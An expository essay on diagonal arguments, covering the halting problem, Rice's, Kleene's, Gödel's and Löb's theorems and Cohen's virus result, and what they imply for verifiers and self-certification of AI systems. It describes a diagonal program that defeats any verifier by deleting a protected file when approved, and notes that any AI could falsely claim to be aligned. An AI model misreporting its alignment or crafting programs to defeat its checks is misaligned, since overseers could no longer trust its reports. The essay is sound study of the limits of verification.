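# Diagonal arguments and the limits of self-verifying AI systems: can a verifier be total, sound and complete?

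## What it means for a verifier to be total, sound and complete

A verifier is a procedure that takes a description of a system and a claim about it, and either accepts the claim or does not. Compiler type checkers and programs that check mathematical proofs line by line are both verifiers. Since the 1930s, logicians have known that such procedures have limits that better engineering cannot remove. Kurt Gödel, Alfred Tarski and Alan Turing each found a limit using a diagonal argument. Roughly, each built a sentence or a program that refers to the method meant to judge it, so that the method must either give a wrong answer or give none. As a result, no algorithm can finish on every program, approve every program that deserves approval and approve no others.

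The question arises for AI when an AI system reviews another's work or approves a change to itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether an algorithm can certify a fixed system, whether the certificate still holds after the system has rewritten its own code, and whether it helps to have one AI supervise the next. Spivack, in *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself*, a self-published essay, argues against the hope that a capable enough AI, given its own source code, might audit itself more thoroughly than any outsider could. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, conclude from theorems of this kind that security can never be 100% guaranteed. How much of this follows depends on what a verifier must do to count as total, sound and complete, and for which systems.

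### The protected file

Suppose a computer holds one file that programs must not delete. A verifier V reads the text of a program p to check the claim that p never deletes the file. For simplicity, programs take no input and have unlimited time and memory, so each has exactly one run, which may be endless. We call p safe if it never deletes the file during that run.

- V is *total* if it finishes on every program text. It need not reach an opinion: "don't know" counts as finishing without accepting.
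- V is *sound* if whatever it accepts is true. In symbols: V accepts p ⇒ p is safe.
- V is *complete* if it accepts every true claim of the kind it judges. Here: p is safe ⇒ V accepts p.

Failing to accept a program is weaker than declaring it unsafe. If a sound verifier does not accept p, its user can conclude nothing about whether p is safe, unless the verifier is also complete.

Each property can fail in its own way. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland list the three failures as non-termination, false alarms and missed errors. According to the slides, analysis tools tend to exhibit only the last two, because an analyser that never terminates is confusing to use.

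The definition covers only procedures that a computer could carry out. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) proposes to classify people, communities and superintelligences as verifiers too. Theorems about algorithms apply to a person or a committee only to the extent that some program could reproduce their verdicts.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, even in a total verifier. A verifier that rejects every program is total and sound, because it never accepts an unsafe one, but it is useless because it also rejects every safe one. A verifier that accepts every program is total and complete, but it accepts the programs that delete the file. Bertrand Meyer, a software engineer writing in Communications of the ACM, compares the first policy to a bank that blocks every card payment as possible fraud. He thinks that if a verifier must give up soundness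 or completeness, it should generally give up completeness, because a missed error does more damage than a false alarm. But he also warns that "false alarms kill an analyzer", because programmers who have to sort through spurious warnings stop using the tool.

Some verifiers fall between these extremes. One could scan the text of p and accept only if it contains no command that touches files or launches other code. This verifier is total and sound, but it rejects every harmless program that saves a report. Another could run p in a sealed copy of the computer for a million steps and accept if p has stopped by then without deleting anything. It is also total and sound, but it rejects safe programs that take longer. A verifier that accepts whenever either of these does is still total and sound, and it rejects fewer safe programs than either one alone. Nothing so far rules out adding more such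 checks indefinitely.

### What algorithms can decide

A program is a piece of text that other programs can read, as compilers and virus scanners do. An interpreter can also run a program from its text, one step at a time. A program can read or run its own text in the same way.

A yes-or-no question about texts or numbers is *computable*, or decidable, when a single algorithm answers it correctly for every input in finite time. "Is n a prime number?" is computable because an algorithm can check whether any smaller number above 1 divides n. Gödel, Turing and Alonzo Church each proposed an exact definition of what algorithms can compute, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* recounts that these definitions turned out to be equivalent. This is why the statement "no algorithm can do it" applies to every programming language and to computers that haven't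 been built yet.

A property is *semi-decidable* if some algorithm accepts exactly the programs that have it, but may run forever on the others. For example, "p deletes the file at some point" is semi-decidable because a verifier can run p and accept when p deletes the file. This verifier is sound and complete for that property, but it is not total because it runs forever if p never deletes the file and never stops.

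Watching a program run cannot establish the opposite claim, that the program never deletes the file, which is the one that matters for safety. If the program runs forever, the watcher never reaches a point at which it could conclude that the file will survive. No other verifier can accept exactly the safe programs either, even if it may run forever on the rest. Suppose V did so. Then one could run V and the watcher on the same program p, alternating their steps. After finitely many steps, V would accept if p is safe, and the watcher would accept if p deletes the file. The combination would be a total, sound and complete verifier, which the diagonal argument rules out. A verifier for the protected file therefore cannot be both sound and complete, even if it is not required to be total.

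A *semantic* property of a program depends only on what the program does, while a *syntactic* property depends on how its code is written. If one program prints the number 4, and another does the same but contains a deletion command in a branch that never runs, the two behave identically and so have the same semantic properties. They differ in whether their text contains a deletion command, which is a syntactic property that a computer can check by reading the code. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of a machine whose description has at most 100 states, which is a structural and decidable property, and observes that safety is semantic because it concerns what the system does rather than its source code. Practical verifiers often check a syntactic property that guarantees the semantic one, as the scan for file commands did above.

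### Theories, proofs and numbers

A *formal theory* is a set of axioms and rules of inference, specified so that a computer can tell whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. A *proof* is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A computer can therefore check a proof mechanically. To find a proof of a given sentence, it can list all possible proofs until it reaches one that works, but if there is none, the search never ends. Provability in a theory is always semi-decidable, but it is not decidable for theories that include a certain amount of arithmetic. A verifier that requires a proof as a certificate with each claim only has to check that proof, so it is total.

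*Peano arithmetic* is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has axioms for zero, for the step from a number to the next one, for addition and for multiplication, and in addition an induction axiom for every formula φ of its language:

$$\varphi(0) \wedge \forall x\,[\varphi(x) \rightarrow \varphi(x+1)] \rightarrow \forall x\,\varphi(x)$$

That is, if zero has a property, and the successor of any number with the property also has it, then every number has it. This gives infinitely many axioms, but a computer can recognise each one by its form.

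A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Consistency matters because in ordinary logic an inconsistent theory proves every sentence. Consistency is weaker than soundness, which requires that everything the theory proves be true. For example, a theory whose single axiom is "every number equals zero" is consistent but not sound, because the axiom is false of the natural numbers.

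A theory about numbers can express claims about sentences and programs if these are coded as numbers. One such code gives each symbol a number and turns a string of symbols into a product of successive primes, each raised to the number of the corresponding symbol. If "0" has the number 1 and "=" has the number 2, the sentence "0 = 0" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factorising 90 recovers the sentence. Other codes work too, provided that a machine can translate in both directions. Proofs are also strings of symbols, so "this string is a proof of that sentence" becomes a relation between two numbers, which arithmetic can express. Records of computations can be coded in the same way. "p never deletes the file" then becomes "no number codes a run of p that ends in a deletion", a sentence of Peano arithmetic that the theory may or may not prove.

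### Where the words change meaning

All three words have other senses in other fields, and "complete" often causes confusion. Logicians call a theory complete if, for every sentence of its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. This definition does not require that what the theory proves be true, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an inconsistent theory is trivially complete. Such a theory is the logical counterpart of a verifier that accepts everything. For a sound theory of arithmetic, the logician's sense coincides with the one used for verifiers. If a sentence φ is true, a complete theory proves either φ or its negation. A sound theory cannot prove the negation, which is false, so it must prove φ. First-order logic, in which Peano arithmetic is written, is complete in yet another sense, because its rules can derive whatever follows from the axioms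 in every possible interpretation. Gödel proved this too, and it does not conflict with his incompleteness theorems.

In program analysis, soundness depends on what the tool claims. The programming-languages researcher Yannis Smaragdakis derives the slogan "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder" in the slides for the talk *From Soundiness to Soundness* (SPLASH 2016). For example, take a sound verifier for the protected file and report every program it does not accept as a suspected deleter. The verifier never accepts a program that deletes the file, so the reports include all the deleters and are therefore complete for the claim "p deletes the file". The talk's abstract describes the resulting confusion over the word "sound". A sound dynamic analysis, which runs the program, typically warns only of true bugs, while a sound static analysis, which reads the code, catches all of them.

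In the theory of interactive proofs, a verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover, and soundness and completeness are defined in terms of probability. Soundness means that any prover, whatever its strategy, has only a small probability of making the verifier accept a false claim. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability, so claims that the verifier accepts with the prover's help count toward completeness.

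Recent papers on AI replace totality with a stronger requirement. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, requires *tractability*, meaning that the verifier finishes in time polynomial in the size of the system. Gumbau Mezquita likewise asks for verification that is infallible, complete and tractable. A verifier that takes 2ⁿ steps on a system of size n is total but not tractable, and for n = 100 it needs about 10³⁰ steps. An impossibility result about tractable verifiers can therefore hold for finite systems that a total, sound and complete verifier could judge, given enough time. Agarwal also claims that any two of soundness, completeness and tractability are available together, but the paper's example of a sound and complete procedure is a solver for neural networks of bounded size. For arbitrary programs and the protected file, the side-by-side argument above shows that unlimited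 time would not help.

The meaning of "total" also varies. In Spivack's essay, a total self-certifier is one that reliably outputs "safe" or "unsafe" for every input, so the term includes correctness and rules out abstaining. From here on, "total" means only that the verifier always finishes, "sound" that it accepts nothing false, and "complete" that it accepts everything true of the kind it judges. These definitions allow no errors unless stated otherwise.

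### Three questions that are easy to run together

The diagonal argument shows that no single verifier V can give the right verdict on every program p.

Undecidability rules out a single verifier that judges every program correctly, but for each program taken alone, some verifier gives the right verdict, because either the one that accepts everything or the one that accepts nothing is correct about it. This is of no use, since it leaves open which of the two to believe. The useful question is whether someone can find good evidence about a particular program p, and undecidability does not rule that out. Writing about termination in Communications of the ACM, Meyer notes that an analyser can easily establish that one trivial loop stops and another never does, and that existing tools give sound answers for very large classes of programs. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov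 Complexity* (2026) likewise applies its limit to universal verification, not to the certification of single instances, and recommends supplying each instance with its own proof.

Verifying even a single program has limits, because a fixed theory neither proves nor refutes some sentences, and one of these may be a claim about that program's safety. Logicians call such a sentence "undecidable", a word they also use for questions that no algorithm answers in general. The two senses differ, since a sentence is undecidable only relative to a theory, and a stronger theory may settle it.

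A system can easily make a true statement about itself. A program that prints "I never delete the protected file" and then stops has done so. But a program that deletes the file could print the same line first, and Spivack rightly observes that any AI system, aligned or not, could report that it is aligned. Self-certification is worth something only if the procedure behind it is sound when applied to the system itself, and someone has grounds to think so. If those grounds come from the system's own reasoning, that reasoning has to establish, among other things, that the system is trustworthy. The same difficulty arises when a system approves changes to itself. The successor is a different program, but it will often judge by the old one's methods, and a system that cannot show those methods to be sound for itself has no obvious way to show that they are sound for its successor.

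## How a program that consults its verifier defeats it

A verifier is itself a program, so another program can contain a copy of it and run it. Take any verifier V for the protected file. The *diagonal program* for V, which we call D, asks V about D and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

```
program D:
    me := the text of this program
    run V on me
    if V accepts:
        delete the protected file
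    stop
```

V only calculates with text, so running it does not affect the file. D therefore deletes the file exactly when V accepts D. The first line of D looks circular because the text of D has to produce the text of D.

### How a program can obtain its own text

D could open the file that stores its code, but some computers deny programs that access. It doesn't need to. The following line of Python, of a kind that Higuchi (2025) explains in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, prints its own text without opening any file:

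```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The line stores a string in `s` and then prints that string with its blanks filled in. Python replaces `%r` with the string itself in quotation marks, and `%%` with a single percent sign. The output is the whole line, character for character. To get the diagonal program, we replace the printing with a question to V:

```
s='s=%r;V(s%%s) and delete()';V(s%s) and delete()
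```

The expression `s%s` now passes the full text of the line to V, and Python calls `delete()` only if V returns true. A self-contained version would also include the code of V and of `delete`, once inside the string and once outside it.

The general result is the recursion theorem, which the American logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. Let f be any algorithm that turns program texts into program texts. Then some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does. The proof needs programs that take a text as input:

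1. For any text x, let q(x) be the text of the program "run program x with x as its input, and if it outputs a program, run that program". Producing q(x) from x only takes pasting.
2. Some program b therefore computes f(q(x)) from x.
3. Let e be q(b). When e runs, it runs b on b, which outputs f(q(b)). This is f(e), and e then runs it.

The texts of e and f(e) may differ, even though both programs do the same thing. For example, if f adds a comment to every program, f(e) is longer than e. To obtain D, let f(x) be the program "run V on the text x, delete the file if V accepts, and stop". Every general-purpose programming language therefore contains a diagonal program for every verifier, even if programs are forbidden to read their own code.

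### What V can do with D

| V, run on the text of D | What D does | Is D safe? | What V fails to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepts | deletes the file | no | sound |
| rejects or answers "don't know" | stops | yes | complete |
| runs forever | waits for V forever | yes | total, and also complete |

As expected from the table, both verifiers from the previous section are sound, but each fails to accept its own diagonal program D, which is harmless. The scan for file commands finds a deletion command in D and does not accept, so D stops. The verifier that runs a program in a sealed copy of the computer for a million steps does not accept either. D has to run all of V before it can stop, and V spends at least one step on every step of D that it simulates, so the simulated D is still running when the million steps are up.

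One could patch V by building a verifier V′ that accepts the text of D and runs V on every other input. V′ is correct about D because D still consults V. But a new diagonal program, which consults V′, defeats V′ in the same way. *The Solver's Paradox for SAT* (Rosko, 2026) works out a series of such extensions in a small formal language, where each verifier settles the claim that defeated the previous one but fails on a new claim.

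### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The *halting problem* asks whether a given program ever stops. Hehner (2015) recounts in *the Halting Collection* that Turing devised it in 1936 to show what computation cannot do. For years programmers knew the result mostly as folklore. The British computer scientist Christopher Strachey (1965) published a proof a few lines long in a letter to The Computer Journal headed "An impossible program". He had never seen a proof in print. Turing had told him one in a railway carriage in 1953, but Strachey had forgotten the details.

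Strachey supposes that a function T returns "true" for every program that stops and "false" for every program that does not. His program P calls T on P itself, then loops forever if the result is "true" and stops if it is "false", so T is wrong about P either way. Boyer and Moore (1982), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, had a computer check a proof that no such function exists, after supplying some of the definitions and intermediate steps.

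The halting problem gives a second proof that no verifier for the protected file is total, sound and complete. Given any program q, write a new program p:

```
program p:
    run q in a sealed copy of the computer
    delete the protected file
```

p reaches its second line only if q stops, so p is safe exactly when q runs forever. If V were total, sound and complete, we could hand it the text of p and read off whether q ever stops, without running either program. No algorithm can do this for every q, so no such V exists. Many ordinary programs have the shape of p: they finish a long calculation and then clean up after it. Any total verifier must get some program of this shape wrong.

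The argument extends beyond files to any semantic property S that some programs have and others lack. Let *idle* be a program that runs forever with no visible effect, and suppose first that idle lacks S. Let a be a program that has S. For any program q, the program "run q in a sealed copy of the computer, then run a" behaves like a and has S if q stops; otherwise it behaves like idle and lacks S. An algorithm that decided S would therefore decide the halting problem. If idle has S, the same argument works for the property of lacking S. *Rice's theorem*, which the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, states that no algorithm decides a semantic property that some programs have and others lack.

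The definition of "behaves like" must exclude running time, because the sealed run of q takes time even though it has no other effect. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the property "stops within a million steps", which a verifier can decide by running the program for a million steps.

Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* derives Rice's theorem from Kleene's recursion theorem instead. Suppose an algorithm decides whether a program has S. Let h send every program that has S to a fixed program b that lacks it, and every other program to a fixed program a that has it. By the recursion theorem, some program n behaves like h(n), so n has S exactly when it lacks S. In the protected-file example, S is safety, program b deletes the file, program a simply stops, and n is the diagonal program.

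### Why "pick any two" is wrong for safety

A verifier for the protected file can be total and sound, or total and complete, but it cannot be both sound and complete, even if it is not total. D proves this more directly than the side-by-side argument in the previous section. If V is sound, it does not accept D, because D would delete the file if V accepted it. D therefore never deletes the file, so it is a safe program that V does not accept, and V is not complete. This argument holds whether or not V finishes.

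By contrast, a verifier for the opposite claim, that p deletes the file at some point, can have any two of totality, soundness and completeness. The watcher from the previous section, which we call W, runs p until p deletes the file, and is sound and complete for this claim.

A diagonal program does not defeat W, because it depends on W returning a verdict, and W never returns one in this case. Let E be a program that runs W on E's own text, stops if W accepts, and deletes the file if W finishes without accepting. W judges E by running it, but E begins by running W on E, which starts to run E again, and so on without end. W therefore never accepts E, and E never deletes anything, so W is right not to accept it.

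A finite record of a run can prove that a program deletes the file, but it can't prove that an endless run is harmless. The same is true when programs take inputs and the claim is that p deletes the file on at least one of them. The watcher can run p on more and more inputs, giving each a few steps in turn, and will eventually find a harmful input if there is one. Semi-decidability puts no bound on how long this takes, and watching the deletion happen is too late to save the file unless the run takes place in a sealed copy.

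Given the text of a sound verifier V, a simple algorithm can write the text of D, a safe program that V does not accept. Rosko compares this to what the logician Emil Post in 1944 called a productive set. For such a set, an algorithm can take any enumerable part and compute a member of the set outside that part. A sound verifier must also miss infinitely many safe programs. If it missed only finitely many, adding them as a list of exceptions would give a sound and complete verifier, which cannot exist.

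Termination on every input is harder still. Consider programs that read a number n, and the claim "p stops whatever n is". Neither this claim nor its denial is semi-decidable:

- Given any program q, let r run q in a sealed copy for n steps, then loop forever if q has stopped by that point and stop otherwise. r stops on every input exactly when q runs forever.
- Let r′ ignore n and run q. r′ fails to stop on some input exactly when q runs forever.

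An algorithm that accepted exactly the programs that always stop, or exactly those that sometimes don't, could be used to confirm, for every program q that runs forever, that q never stops. Combined with a procedure that runs q and waits for it to stop, it would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Unlike a deletion, a failure to stop leaves no record. Even a hypothetical device that could determine whether any program stops on a given input could not decide for every program p whether p always stops, although it could decide whether p ever deletes the file. It is therefore harder in general to verify that a system "always answers eventually" than to verify that it never does some particular thing.

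### The common form of these arguments

In 1969 the mathematician F. William Lawvere showed that a single calculation underlies many diagonal arguments. He worked in category theory, an abstract theory of mathematical structures and the maps between them, but Yanofsky and Higuchi both give versions with ordinary sets. Imagine a table whose rows and columns carry the same labels, with E(a, x) as the entry in row a and column x. Let α be any operation on the entries. Going down the diagonal and applying α to each entry gives the function g(x) = α(E(x, x)). If g appears in the table as row a, then at column a:

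$$E(a,a) = g(a) = \alpha(E(a,a))$$

So α leaves the entry E(a, a) unchanged, which makes it a *fixed point* of α. In this version of *Lawvere's fixed-point theorem*, if the rows include every function from labels to entries, then every operation on the entries has a fixed point. Therefore, if some operation changes every entry, as swapping "yes" and "no" does, at least one function is missing from the rows.

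For the protected file, let the labels be programs that read a text, and let E(a, x) be "yes" if program a deletes the file when it reads x. If a verifier could work out every entry, a program could read x, use the verifier to find E(x, x), and delete the file exactly when that entry is "no". This program's row in the table is g, with α swapping "yes" and "no". The entry in its own column would have to be both "yes" and "no", so the verifier cannot exist. Kleene's theorem uses the same calculation, with the behaviours of programs as entries and the effect of a transformation f as α. In that case the required row does exist, so the result is a fixed point rather than a contradiction.

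Higuchi warns that the formula does not prove these theorems by itself, because each application has to show which functions the rows include. For ordinary sets and all functions between them, a table can include every function only if there is a single possible entry. Computability theory avoids this limit because its rows contain only functions that programs compute, and some programs never return a value. Yanofsky also notes that the argument does not need the diagonal, because changing at least one entry in every row is enough. He asks whether self-reference really matters in these arguments but does not answer the question.

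Rosko's paper gives a version made for verifiers. What Rosko calls a *certification structure* is, roughly, a language in which one can negate an expression, apply it to two copies of the same input, and say that some witness makes it true. A witness might be a proof. A verifier v is an expression of the language, and it accepts a claim if some witness makes it do so. From any v these operations build a claim G_v that is equivalent to its own non-acceptance:

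$$G_v \Leftrightarrow v \text{ does not accept } G_v$$

Acceptance and truth therefore cannot agree at G_v. If v is sound there, G_v is true and v does not accept it. Gödel's sentence about provability has the same form. The proof requires v to be expressible in the language, but v need not run within any time limit or even be computable. Whether v misses a true claim or accepts a false one can depend on the arbitrary choice of code in which claims are written. Rosko gives a verifier that looks only at the first bit of a claim's code. It misses a true claim under one code and accepts a false one when every bit of that code is flipped.

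Luo and Xu (2026), in *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness*, describe the same situation as an *anti-acceptance relation*, in which a claim is true exactly when the evaluator does not accept it. Their evaluator can accept a claim, reject it or leave it undecided. They prove that a sound evaluator must leave such a claim undecided, and that the claim is then true. The evaluator need not be an algorithm, so the lemma could also apply to a committee whose deliberations no program can imitate, if someone writes a program that waits for the committee's published verdict and deletes the file on approval. A sound committee would withhold approval, and the program would then do no harm. But the lemma applies only if someone can construct such a claim, which may be impossible for a committee that doesn't publish its verdicts.

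### Cohen's result on computer viruses

The diagonal program entered computer security in the 1980s, when the computer scientist Fred Cohen applied it to virus detection. He formally defined a computer virus as a program that alters other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly a modified one. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, describes a "contradictory virus", which runs a supposed virus detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector returns "no". If the detector returns "yes", the program never infects anything, so the detector is wrong. If it returns "no", the program spreads, so the detector is wrong again. Cohen concludes that no procedure can precisely determine from a program's text whether it is a virus.

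His pseudocode passes the program's own name to the detector, and the recursion theorem justifies that step. The theorem also explains how a virus can obtain its own text, which it needs to copy itself. In ERCIM News, Marion places the theorem at the core of the study of self-reproducing machines.

Cohen also shows that no scanner can always determine whether a program is a rewritten version of a known virus. Suppose a procedure could determine whether any two programs are equivalent. Cohen builds two versions of a virus that each run this procedure on the pair. If the result is "equivalent", one prints 1 and the other prints 0. If the result is "different", they behave identically, so the procedure is wrong in either case.

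None of this protects any particular virus from detection. Cohen's example virus puts the line 1234567 at the top of every program it infects, and a scanner can stop it by refusing to run programs that start with that line. An attacker who knows about the scanner can change the line to 123456. Cohen expected viruses and defences to coexist in a shifting balance, and he suggested tolerating false alarms and missed viruses to catch many other viruses. In the abstract of his journal article *Computer Viruses* (1987), he claims only that defence is infeasible "in large classes of systems".

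Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, likewise says that impossible does not mean hopeless, and recommends solutions that work well in practice "even if nothing can work in theory". This concedes a little too much, because a scanner that approves only programs it can show to be clean is sound in theory as well as in practice. It does raise false alarms, and their number depends on the programs people actually submit.

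Another option is to watch programs as they run. This works well for the protected file, because the operating system can refuse the deletion. Cohen was less hopeful about viruses, because they make the same requests to the operating system as legitimate programs do. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus by his definition. To block viruses this way, someone would first have to specify which requests are illegitimate.

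### One procedure for all programs

As the previous section explained, the theorem rules out one verifier for all programs, but not a suitable verifier for each. In symbols, it excludes

$$\exists V\ \forall p:\ V \text{ is right about } p$$

and leaves

$$\forall p\ \exists V:\ V \text{ is right about } p$$

The second statement is true but is little help. Consider a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and deletes the protected file if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted since the eighteenth century. Either "always accept" or "never accept" is a total, sound and complete verifier for this one program, but nobody knows which.

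The same holds for any finite collection of programs, because a finite table can store all the right answers, though someone still has to find them. The size of a Turing machine, the simple model computer on which Turing based his definition, is its number of states. Rosko reports that a collaboration has settled which five-state machines halt, with a computer-checked proof. For some six-state machines, halting is an open problem resembling the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved question about numbers. The halting theorem implies that no single method will work at every size, but it does not imply that the remaining six-state cases are unanswerable.

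Rosko's formal language gives a rough idea of how much longer a verifier must become to handle longer claims. In that language, the diagonal claim is only nine bits longer than the verifier it defeats, so a verifier that is right about every claim up to a given length must be almost that long itself, or longer.

The limit holds even if the verifier never examines itself. V may run on a separate computer and be written by a different team, because D needs only a copy of V, or of any program that gives the same verdicts. Keeping V secret makes it harder for an attacker to write D, but D is still a possible program, and V gives either a wrong verdict on it or none. Moving verification outside the system may be wise for other reasons, such as keeping the system from tampering with the result, but the theorem still applies.

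An outsider who knows that V is sound can conclude that D is safe, because D deletes the file only if V accepts D. V cannot soundly accept D on these grounds, even though the reasoning is short and correct. If V accepts every program it can prove safe, then it must be unable to prove that V is sound.

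## What a proof system cannot prove about itself

A formal theory T can serve as a verifier for the protected file. The verifier lists the proofs of T one by one and accepts a program p when one of them ends in the sentence "p never deletes the file". This verifier is sound if T is sound, but it isn't total.

The diagonal program for this verifier searches the proofs of T for a proof that the program itself never deletes the file, and deletes the file if it finds one. Let G be the sentence "this program never deletes the file", which is true exactly when T does not prove it. If T is sound, it cannot prove G, because G would then be false. So G is true, and T cannot prove its negation either. Any sound theory that can express claims about programs therefore leaves some true safety claim unproved.

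Gödel reached this kind of result in 1931, before anyone had defined what a program is. His argument assumes only that T is consistent, a weaker assumption than soundness. The consistency of T can be written in T as a sentence about numbers, and if T is strong enough, part of the argument can also be formalized in T. This leads to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that T cannot prove its own consistency.

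### The diagonal lemma and Gödel's sentence

Suppose that T contains *Robinson arithmetic*, a weak theory without induction whose seven axioms describe zero, the next number, addition and multiplication. T can then prove the result of any particular finite calculation. For any number n, T either proves that n codes a proof of φ or proves that it doesn't, whichever is true.

The *diagonal lemma* states that for every formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence ψ such that

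$$T \vdash \psi \leftrightarrow A(\ulcorner \psi \urcorner)$$

Here ⊢ means "proves", and ⌜ψ⌝ is the numeral for the code number of ψ. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* first explains the construction in English. The diagonalization of a phrase is the sentence formed by writing the phrase in quotation marks and then again without them. For example, the diagonalization of "is short" is the sentence *"is short" is short*. The diagonalization of "has an unprovable diagonalization" is the sentence *"has an unprovable diagonalization" has an unprovable diagonalization*. This sentence is about the diagonalization of the quoted phrase, which is the sentence itself.

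In arithmetic, the construction goes as follows:

1. Let diag be the function that takes the code of a formula B(x) and returns the code of the sentence B(⌜B⌝). Computing it only takes substitution, so arithmetic can express it.
2. Given A, let B(x) be the formula "A holds of diag(x)".
3. Let ψ be B(⌜B⌝). By the definition of B, ψ is equivalent to "A holds of diag(⌜B⌝)". But diag(⌜B⌝) is the code of B(⌜B⌝), which is ψ. T can do this calculation, so it proves the equivalence.

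Kleene's recursion theorem uses the same device, a program applied to its own text. The lemma guarantees only that ψ and A(⌜ψ⌝) have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the common description of ψ as a sentence that says of itself that it has property A can mislead.

Let □φ abbreviate "some number codes a proof of φ in T". Applying the lemma to "x is the code of an unprovable sentence" gives Gödel's sentence G, for which

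$$T \vdash G \leftrightarrow \neg\Box G$$

The sentence about the diagonal program has the same property, so it can also serve as G.

*First incompleteness theorem.* If T is consistent, it does not prove G. Suppose T did prove G. Some number would then code the proof, and T could check this and prove □G. But T also proves that G is equivalent to ¬□G, so it would prove ¬□G as well and be inconsistent.

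Showing that T does not prove ¬G requires more than consistency. Suppose T is consistent and proves ¬G. By the equivalence, T also proves □G, which says that some number codes a proof of G. There is no such number, because T does not prove G. So T has proved a false existence claim, even though it can also prove, for each particular number, that the number does not code a proof of G. A consistent theory can do this, so Gödel added an assumption that rules it out. Under that assumption, T proves neither G nor ¬G. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption by using a different sentence, roughly "for every proof of this sentence, there is a proof of its negation with a smaller code".

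If T is consistent, G is true, because G is equivalent to the statement that T cannot prove G. We could add G to T as an axiom, but the new theory would have its own Gödel sentence. Some weaker theories are complete and decidable. Mojżesz Presburger showed this in 1929 for the theory of addition on the natural numbers, without multiplication, and Tarski showed it for the first-order arithmetic of the real numbers.

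### The second incompleteness theorem

Let ⊥ stand for the false sentence 0 = 1. The consistency of T is then the sentence ¬□⊥, which logicians also write Con(T). The proof that T does not prove G assumed only that T is consistent. If T can carry out that proof itself, T proves ¬□⊥ → ¬□G. To do so, T and its provability predicate need to meet three conditions, for all sentences φ and χ:

- **P1.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. Given a proof of φ, T can check it by calculation.
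- **P2.** T proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ). Joining a proof of φ → χ to a proof of φ gives a proof of χ.
- **P3.** T proves □φ → □□φ. This is P1 again, except that now T has to prove it.

David Hilbert and Paul Bernays stated conditions of this kind in 1939, and Martin Löb simplified them in 1955. Peano arithmetic meets all three. According to *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, P1 and P2 are easy to show, while P3 takes about a dozen tedious pages.

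With these conditions, T proves each of the following:

1. G → (□G → ⊥), because G implies ¬□G.
2. □G → □(□G → ⊥), from 1 by P1 and P2.
3. □G → (□□G → □⊥), from 2 by P2.
4. □G → □□G, by P3.
5. □G → □⊥, from 3 and 4.

Line 5 is equivalent to ¬□⊥ → ¬□G. Suppose T proves its own consistency, ¬□⊥. Then T proves ¬□G, and therefore G. By the first theorem, T is inconsistent. So a consistent theory that meets P1–P3 cannot prove its own consistency.

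The result depends on which formula expresses provability. Rosser's formula counts φ as provable only if φ has a proof and no proof of ¬φ has a smaller code. If T is consistent, this definition covers exactly the same sentences as the usual one. But T can easily prove that ⊥ is not provable in Rosser's sense. T has a short proof of ¬⊥, so it only needs to check that none of the finitely many smaller numbers codes a proof of ⊥. This check does not rule out proofs of ⊥ with larger codes, and Rosser's formula does not meet all three conditions.

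### Löb's theorem

The reflection principle □φ → φ is the claim that if T proves φ, then φ is true. Anyone who relies on T accepts this for every φ. By *Löb's theorem*, T itself can prove □φ → φ only if it proves φ.

The proof adapts Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" seems to prove that Santa Claus exists. Löb replaced truth with provability, which arithmetic can express. Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula "if x is the code of a provable sentence, then φ" gives a sentence ψ that is equivalent to □ψ → φ.

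| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | from 1 |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | from 2 by P1 |
| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | from 3 by P2 |
| 5 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | from 4 by P2 |
| 6 | □ψ → □□ψ | P3 |
| 7 | □ψ → □φ | from 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □φ → φ | assumption |
| 9 | □ψ → φ | from 7 and 8 |
| 10 | ψ | from 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □ψ | from 10 by P1 |
| 12 | φ | from 9 and 11 |

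The assumption enters only at line 8. Everything before it holds for any φ.

The second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is ⊥. The sentence ¬□⊥, which expresses T's consistency, is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, so if T proved its own consistency, it would also prove ⊥ by Löb's theorem. Leon Henkin asked in 1952 whether a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability is provable. Löb's theorem shows that it is, because T proves □H → H.

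Conversely, if T proves φ, it trivially proves □φ → φ. So T proves the reflection principle for exactly the sentences it proves. Take the program from the previous section that deletes the protected file if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. If Peano arithmetic could prove "if Peano arithmetic proves this program safe, then it is safe", it could also prove the program safe, and with it Goldbach's conjecture. So we cannot use the theory to establish that it is reliable on this question before we look for the answer.

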